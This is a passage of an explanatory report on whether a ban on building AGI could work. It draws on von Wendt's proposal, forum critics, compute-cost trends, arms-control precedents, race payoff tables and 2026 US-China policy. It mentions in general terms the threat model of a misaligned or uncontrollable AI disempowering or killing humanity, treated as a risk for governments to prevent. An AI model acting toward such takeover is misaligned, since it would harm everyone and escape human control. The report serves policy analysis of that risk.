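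The yearly chance of a ban failing would also change over time, rising as AGI became cheaper to build and perhaps falling if a taboo took hold. If alignment is difficult but possible, von Wendt's ban has to last only until researchers solve it. If alignment is impossible, which is his most pessimistic hypothesis, he needs a permanent ban, which jbash considers hopeless.

### How many actors could build it?

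The most expensive AI training run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses data from the research group Epoch AI. A single run is only part of what a developer spends. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Very few organisations can spend that much, so the number that could be first to build AGI is probably closer to five than to 100.

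But a ban also has to stop latecomers. Once AGI is possible, the cost of building it should fall as chips and training methods improve. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed in initial training to bring a language model to a given level of ability had fallen by about a factor of three each year. Later estimates for recent models suggest a much faster decline, but they are very uncertain.

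Suppose the first AGI would cost $1 billion to train. If chips and methods both kept improving at these rates, the cost would fall to $10 million, the price of von Wendt's black hole, in about three years. If a ban ended all research into better methods but chips kept getting cheaper, the same drop would take about eleven and a half years. These figures assume that the latecomers know how to build AGI, and a ban on research might keep them from finding out. Still, the figures make jbash's estimate of less than ten years look plausible, and they show why the commenter who talked about the 1970s thought a permanent ban would have to extend to chip factories. Epoch AI projects that, without any ban, tens or hundreds of models will have been trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations by 2030.

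Latecomers can start by downloading an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the best was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and it was 93 days behind. When Moonshot released the weights in November, the gap had been 64 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

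Other measures give a somewhat longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, so developers may be tuning open models to the public tests.

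A lag of three months, or even ten, is alarming if a ban comes late. If a laboratory builds something close to AGI before governments act, others may soon have a model nearly as good, and nobody can recall weights that people have already copied. But the lag doesn't mean anyone could build AGI three months after the leading companies stopped. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) explains the steady lag mainly by a gap in compute that has not grown much. Companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can partly catch up by training on the outputs of the leaders' models, but they probably can't catch up completely. If the leaders stopped, their followers would lose this help and would have to continue with far less compute.

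Downloading a model is also easier than running it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that one gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier, at least on benchmarks. But Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it would need about 47 such cards just to fit in memory, and training a better model would take far more. For now, then, jbash's programme of restricting large clusters and leaving gamers alone would cover nearly everyone who could plausibly build AGI, though it would cover fewer of them each year.

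### Nuclear power and biological weapons

One commenter thought the critics were giving up on the best way to reduce the danger. The commenter argued that people could forgo things they had strong incentives to build, because they had made nuclear power rare to stop nuclear weapons from spreading and had banned biological weapons "almost fully successfully". When someone replied that the United States, which has nuclear weapons itself, enforced the nuclear rules, the commenter pointed to treaties that many countries enforce together.

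Nuclear power is a weaker precedent than this suggests. About 30 countries run reactors, which supply roughly a tenth of the world's electricity, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects its members' right to peaceful nuclear energy. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* pages do list nuclear power among the technologies that people have held back from, along with geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. But construction slowed largely because reactors were expensive and accidents such as Chernobyl frightened the public, rather than because of a deliberate decision to prevent proliferation.

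The treaty's record on weapons is more relevant. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than could build them. Inspectors concentrate on the materials and plants needed to make a bomb, much as jbash would concentrate on large clusters. That record is impressive if the aim is to keep the number of nuclear powers small. But a ban on AGI has to prevent anyone from building it, including the most powerful countries, which the treaty allowed to keep their bombs.

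The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, does aim to eliminate a whole class of weapons. But it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had helped to create it, secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme for well over a decade afterwards. The convention could survive this because the weapons stayed in storage, but on von Wendt's premises a single secret AGI would be enough to kill everyone. Biological weapons were also comparatively easy to give up. They are hard to control on a battlefield and have no consumer market, whereas AGI would be useful to almost every industry. The United States had already abandoned its own biological weapons programme in 1969, when it had nuclear weapons to rely on.

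An example from genetics is closer to HarrisonDurland's lone defector. Scientists broadly agreed that it was too early to create babies with edited genes, and many countries prohibited it. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced that he had done it anyway. A court sent him to prison, and his colleagues' condemnation probably discouraged others, so the restraint largely recovered. A ban on AGI might not be able to recover after one violation. In these cases, governments and scientists held back useful or powerful technologies for decades, which supports von Wendt's hope for a delay but not a claim that nobody will ever cheat.

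### Slowing down instead

The commenter who wanted to slow AI just enough for alignment research to finish first thought this was far more feasible than stopping AI. As an example, the commenter cited MTAIR, a project that models the risks of advanced AI and treats an early warning of its arrival as extra time for safety research. The commenter described von Wendt as pessimistic about technical alignment and very optimistic about governance. The commenter thought that most people on LessWrong were pessimistic or unsure about both, and that von Wendt would persuade more of them if he explained why slowing down was not the better plan.

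Slowing down "just enough" has a practical advantage, because nobody has to stop every possible builder for 200 years. But people would still have to know when alignment research has finished, and if AGI became possible before then, they would have to stop when the temptation to finish it was greatest.

Von Wendt also supported slowing down, and he denied being an optimist about governance. Of the strategies on the commenter's map, he preferred improving institutions, norms and trust so that people would be more likely to make the right decisions later. He wrote that if enough people understood that building a misaligned AGI would be really stupid, perhaps those with the necessary technology wouldn't do it, "at least for a while".

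## Would competition defeat the proposal?

The commenter who called superintelligence inevitable thought that a ban on AGI would eventually collapse, even if governments agreed to it and everyone obeyed at first. The ban was "not incentive compatible", an economist's phrase for rules that people do better by breaking. Any state or company able to build a superintelligence would gain power by doing so, and power helps with almost any aim. Even an actor with good intentions would therefore have a reason to cheat, and would know that its rivals did too. The commenter concluded that, in the long run, the only way to avoid a misaligned superintelligence was to build an aligned one.

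jbash thought competition would spoil the search for alignment as well. Von Wendt would let people build AGI once somebody has solved alignment, so whoever solves it first could shape the whole future to suit their own values. jbash expected rivals to race for that prize and to deploy any apparent solution as soon as they could. People under that kind of pressure become "sure" that something will work when it won't. They would also develop everything else they needed in advance, so as to be ready the moment a solution seemed to arrive. jbash compared these preparations to time bombs. Von Wendt agreed, which was a serious concession, because it means that his condition for lifting the ban gives people a reason to get ready to break it.

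Climate policy has gone badly, and jbash considered it a much easier problem than preventing AGI. A country that burns more coal than it promised gets some economic advantage, but it doesn't get an unstoppable weapon or the power to impose its values on everyone else. The comparison leaves out a point von Wendt made later. To slow climate change, countries must give up fuels they already depend on, but nobody would have to give up an AGI because none exists yet.

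### The payoff table

Von Wendt had already told the first commenter that he thought the race made no sense. He wrote that it is a fallacy to prefer that Google build superintelligence before "the Chinese" do, because a misaligned system would have the same consequences whoever built it. He also argued that nobody would lose money by holding back, since investors would get no return from a system that killed them.

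The commenter who had cited treaties on nuclear and biological weapons made a similar argument with a payoff table. This report adds the labels, and the first figure in each cell is A's payoff.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −∞, 5 − ∞ |
| **A builds** | 5 − ∞, −∞ | −∞, −∞ |

The commenter called this a prisoner's dilemma in which the best case for defecting is "identical to suicide". The comparison to suicide is right, but in a prisoner's dilemma each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Here, if B holds back, A gets 0 by holding back and minus infinity by building, because adding 5 to an infinite loss changes nothing. If B builds, A loses everything either way. A never gains by building, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma, and the table supports restraint more strongly than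 the commenter's label suggests.

Treating catastrophe as an infinite loss makes the case too easy, though. The expected loss is then infinite however unlikely the catastrophe is, so anyone who took these numbers literally would refuse to build AGI even at a risk of one in a trillion. The companies now racing to build AGI also don't believe that catastrophe is certain.

### The same game with finite numbers

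The following numbers are invented for illustration. Winning the race is worth 5, a rival's win is worth −5, and a catastrophe is worth −100 to everyone. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if one side races and 12 per cent if two equal sides race, because each then takes more risks. A's expected payoffs are:

- Racing alone: 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5
- Staying out while B races: 0.9 × (−5) − 0.1 × 100 = −14.5
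- Both racing: −0.12 × 100 = −12, since A is as likely to win as to lose
- Both holding back: 0

A does better by matching B, whether B holds back or races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, in that neither side gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

Now suppose both sides think the risk with a single racer is only 2 per cent. Racing alone is then worth +2.9, so each side would race even if the other did not. A should also race if B does, unless a second racer more than triples the danger. This *is* a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides race although both would be better off if neither did. With these payoffs, racing alone becomes worthwhile when the risk falls below about 4.8 per cent.

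Above that level, A should hold back if it is confident enough that B will do the same. How confident it has to be varies enormously with its other beliefs:

| What A believes | How sure A must be that B will hold back |
|---|---|
| Risk is 10% with one racer, 12% with two | 31% |
| The same, but B's win would be worth −50 | 81% |
| Risk is 10% if A wins, 30% if B wins | 72% |
| Risk is 5% with one racer, 6% with two | 94% |
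| Risk is 2% with one racer | Certainty isn't enough |

The third row shows where von Wendt's reply about Google and China is weakest. He is right that it doesn't matter who builds a *misaligned* superintelligence. But a company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals will believe that who builds the system affects whether it will be misaligned. Every company can think it is the more careful one, even though they can't all be right.

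So the commenter who said a ban would be incompatible with everyone's incentives was implicitly assuming a low risk or very little trust, while von Wendt was assuming a risk so high that trust hardly matters.

### Coordination by common knowledge

Von Wendt returned to the problem in a follow-up essay on the EA Forum, where he asked what people could do if regulation wasn't feasible. He proposed common knowledge as an alternative. Citing research by De Freitas and colleagues, he argued that it helps people cooperate because each person knows the right thing to do and knows that the others know it too and will act accordingly. Drivers stop at a red light partly to avoid a fine, but mainly because they know that everybody else expects them to. Money and languages work in a similar way.

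Learning each other's view of the risk is the right remedy for rivals in an assurance game. Suppose A and B both put the risk at 10 per cent, but each suspects the other of putting it at 2 per cent. They may race out of fear, and they could stop if each learned what the other really thought. But if both sincerely believe the risk is 2 per cent, learning that they agree gives them no reason to stop.

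Von Wendt writes that to prevent uncontrollable AI, the overlap between the people who want to build it and the people who can must be "precisely zero". He relies on common knowledge to reduce the number who want to build it, and on restrictions on computing power to reduce the number who can.

Von Wendt is hopeful partly because hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, and even terrorists usually want to destroy only parts of it. He also thinks the danger is fairly easy to explain, and he notes that the public was already worried and that most of the few people with the necessary technology seemed at least partly aware of the risk. But he says little research has been done on what makes an AI uncontrollable, so nobody can draw clear red lines. Developers who don't understand how a neural network works internally may overestimate their control over it. Many people doubt the danger because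 they have never seen an AI get out of hand, and the number of people able to build such an AI may grow quickly. Others don't try to coordinate because they think AGI is inevitable, a belief he fears could be self-fulfilling and deadly.

One of von Wendt's barriers undermines his own case more than he admits. He says that holding back has no real costs, but also that there are "huge potential economic benefits" in an AI that is almost, but not quite, uncontrollable. Because nobody knows where AI becomes uncontrollable, a company could end up building a misaligned superintelligence while only trying to build the most profitable system that is still safe.

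In the LessWrong thread, von Wendt defended common sense by citing the Darwin Awards, satirical prizes for people who do fatally stupid things. He argued that the awards exist because almost nobody does such things. But jbash pointed out that those dangers are familiar and fall on the person responsible.

jbash also noted that when other people do these things, you have no new reason to do them yourself. This seems the most important difference. Nobody has to eat an unknown mushroom because a neighbour might eat it first, but in the game above, a rival's decision to race can make racing the better choice. jbash added that almost everyone thinks it stupid to start a war you will lose, and people still start them. Presumably they expect to win, much as a developer may expect its AGI to be safe.

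Von Wendt's better example is nuclear deterrence. He argues that the superpowers avoided nuclear war mainly because each knew that attacking would bring retaliation and leave it worse off. He calls this equilibrium fragile, and values each year without a nuclear war for the extra time it gives. Deterrence also depends on both sides having seen what nuclear weapons do, which is not yet true of AGI.

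### Attempts to change the game

The physicist Max Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, argued against a strategy that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called the "entente". A coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would then win over other countries with the threat of its military superiority and the offer of a share in AI's benefits. Tegmark thought this would virtually guarantee that China raced too, and that both sides would cut corners on safety. He called it a "suicide race" because both sides would lose massively if either reached the finish, whereas an ordinary arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser.

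Tegmark's alternative resembles von Wendt's. Countries would go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, meaning controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. Developers could release an AGI only after giving a quantitative guarantee of its safety, as the makers of jet engines do. Tegmark thinks the United States and China would each adopt such standards for their own benefit, just as they regulate drugs and aircraft. They would then have reason to coordinate and to press other countries to do the same.

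This would be an attractive way out because neither side would have to trust the other at first. But an unsafe drug mostly harms patients in the country that approves it, while a rival's misaligned AGI would harm everyone. In the worked example, a country that holds back while its rival races gets −14.5, and joining the race improves this to −12. Tegmark's argument works only if a second racer raises the risk considerably. If the risk rose from 10 per cent to more than 14.5 per cent, staying out would be better even when the rival raced. His claim about cutting corners suggests that the risk would rise, but he doesn't estimate by how much.

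One reader objected that the winning move was to reach an agreement, which is different from not playing, and that treaties on nuclear weapons and climate had been failing. Another thought the real disagreement was over whether losing control of AI would be worse than near-permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who fears authoritarian rule much more than Tegmark does is in the second row of the table above and will demand much more assurance before holding back.

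*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) examines why companies and governments want AGI. Aguirre argues that companies want it because it could replace workers one for one, and labour accounts for a large share of a world economy of about $100 trillion. Governments fear that the first country to get it will have an insurmountable military advantage. He thinks both are wrong to assume that whoever builds AGI will control it, since it would absorb power rather than grant it. If leaders came to believe this, winning would lose most of its value, and racing alone would look bad even at a fairly low risk of catastrophe.

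Aguirre would keep AI tools but prevent systems from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He proposes hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI, with security features in the chips to help enforce them. A few companies make the specialised hardware, so inspectors could work through their supply chain. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, while makers of more limited systems would get some legal protection. Liability can't help after an extinction, but it could make it less profitable to build systems that come close to combining all three. The caps would also let each side check the other's compliance rather than rely only on its word. Aguirre says the main thing missing is political and social will.

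In *An easy coordination problem?* (April 2026), Katja Grace asked what was so difficult about coordinating. Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were among the people racing to build AGI while warning of its dangers. They are rich, powerful and clever, and she doubted that a joint decision to pause would fail for lack of cooperation or a way to verify it. China's leader would have to agree too, but she wondered whether anyone had tried very hard to persuade him. "I don't feel like they are bringing their A game to this," she wrote.

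### The race in 2026

Grace soon got a partial answer. In September, Amodei proposed that developers "pace the frontier", and Altman and Musk agreed, according to the Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), which calls the phrase "incredibly hollow". Rival executives can evidently endorse the same slogan, but any company that slowed down alone would still fall behind. China dismissed the American warnings as "fearmongering". However, Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) reports that China's minister of state security did publish an essay on six main risks from AI, including the threat to the country's political regime.

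Donald Trump refused as well. On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and compared talk of extinction to what he regards as hoaxes, such as global warming. He accused people who want a slowdown of trying to halt American progress when the country was "leading China by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera report. He also opposed cooperating with China on the technology, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". He therefore holds the beliefs in the bottom row of the table, that the risk is small and the lead is valuable. His public statements make von Wendt's task harder, because it is now common knowledge that one of the two most important players doesn't accept the premise.

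Governments can override a company's commercial interests, however, as the United States does by limiting what Nvidia, an American maker of AI chips, may sell to China. The most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get with a licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In November the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions and extended them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. These rules hold back a rival country and do nothing to slow AGI research in the United States, but they show that commercial pressure need not decide the outcome if the government wants to intervene.

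Some legislators want to go much further. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that in September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, while technology executives were urging the United Nations to act. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which is much closer to what von Wendt calls AGI. It also includes any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is close to his uncontrollable AI. The bill would pause advanced development until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

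A national ban alone would leave the United States as the player who stays out while a rival races. Sanders and Casar try to avoid this with a bill that would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against development elsewhere, but Trump would probably have to sign it. In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to support a similar ban proposed by Alex Sobel, but the government said this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

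### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Talks between the US and China have moved faster than their leaders' speeches suggest. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in May to resume discussions of AI safety. They held a first dialogue in September. During Xi Jinping's state visit that month, they agreed to meet again in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the obstacles, including mutual mistrust and accusations of AI theft.

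In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could produce AI whose goals conflict with people's expectations and which threatens human survival. This is very close to von Wendt's argument. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) cautions that some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view, and that it doesn't include a call to slow down. Chinese developers talk openly about systems that improve themselves, and Zhipu, a leading company, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs's impression is that these companies increasingly take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If so, they may expect to win something they can control, a belief Aguirre thinks is mistaken.

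Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Trump said they had agreed on "some joint guardrails". According to AsiaOne, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, explained that humans should be involved in any major military action. Bessent also said American laboratories had to keep their lead. The new chip restrictions had come only days before the meeting. By 28 November neither side had explained how the military agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

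None of these agreements limits how powerful an AI either country may build. The incident channel might matter most for von Wendt's plan, because if both governments knew about a serious accident, and each knew that the other knew, they could change their estimates of the risk together. That depends on each government being willing to report its own failures to a rival. As of 17 November, the two governments had not announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).
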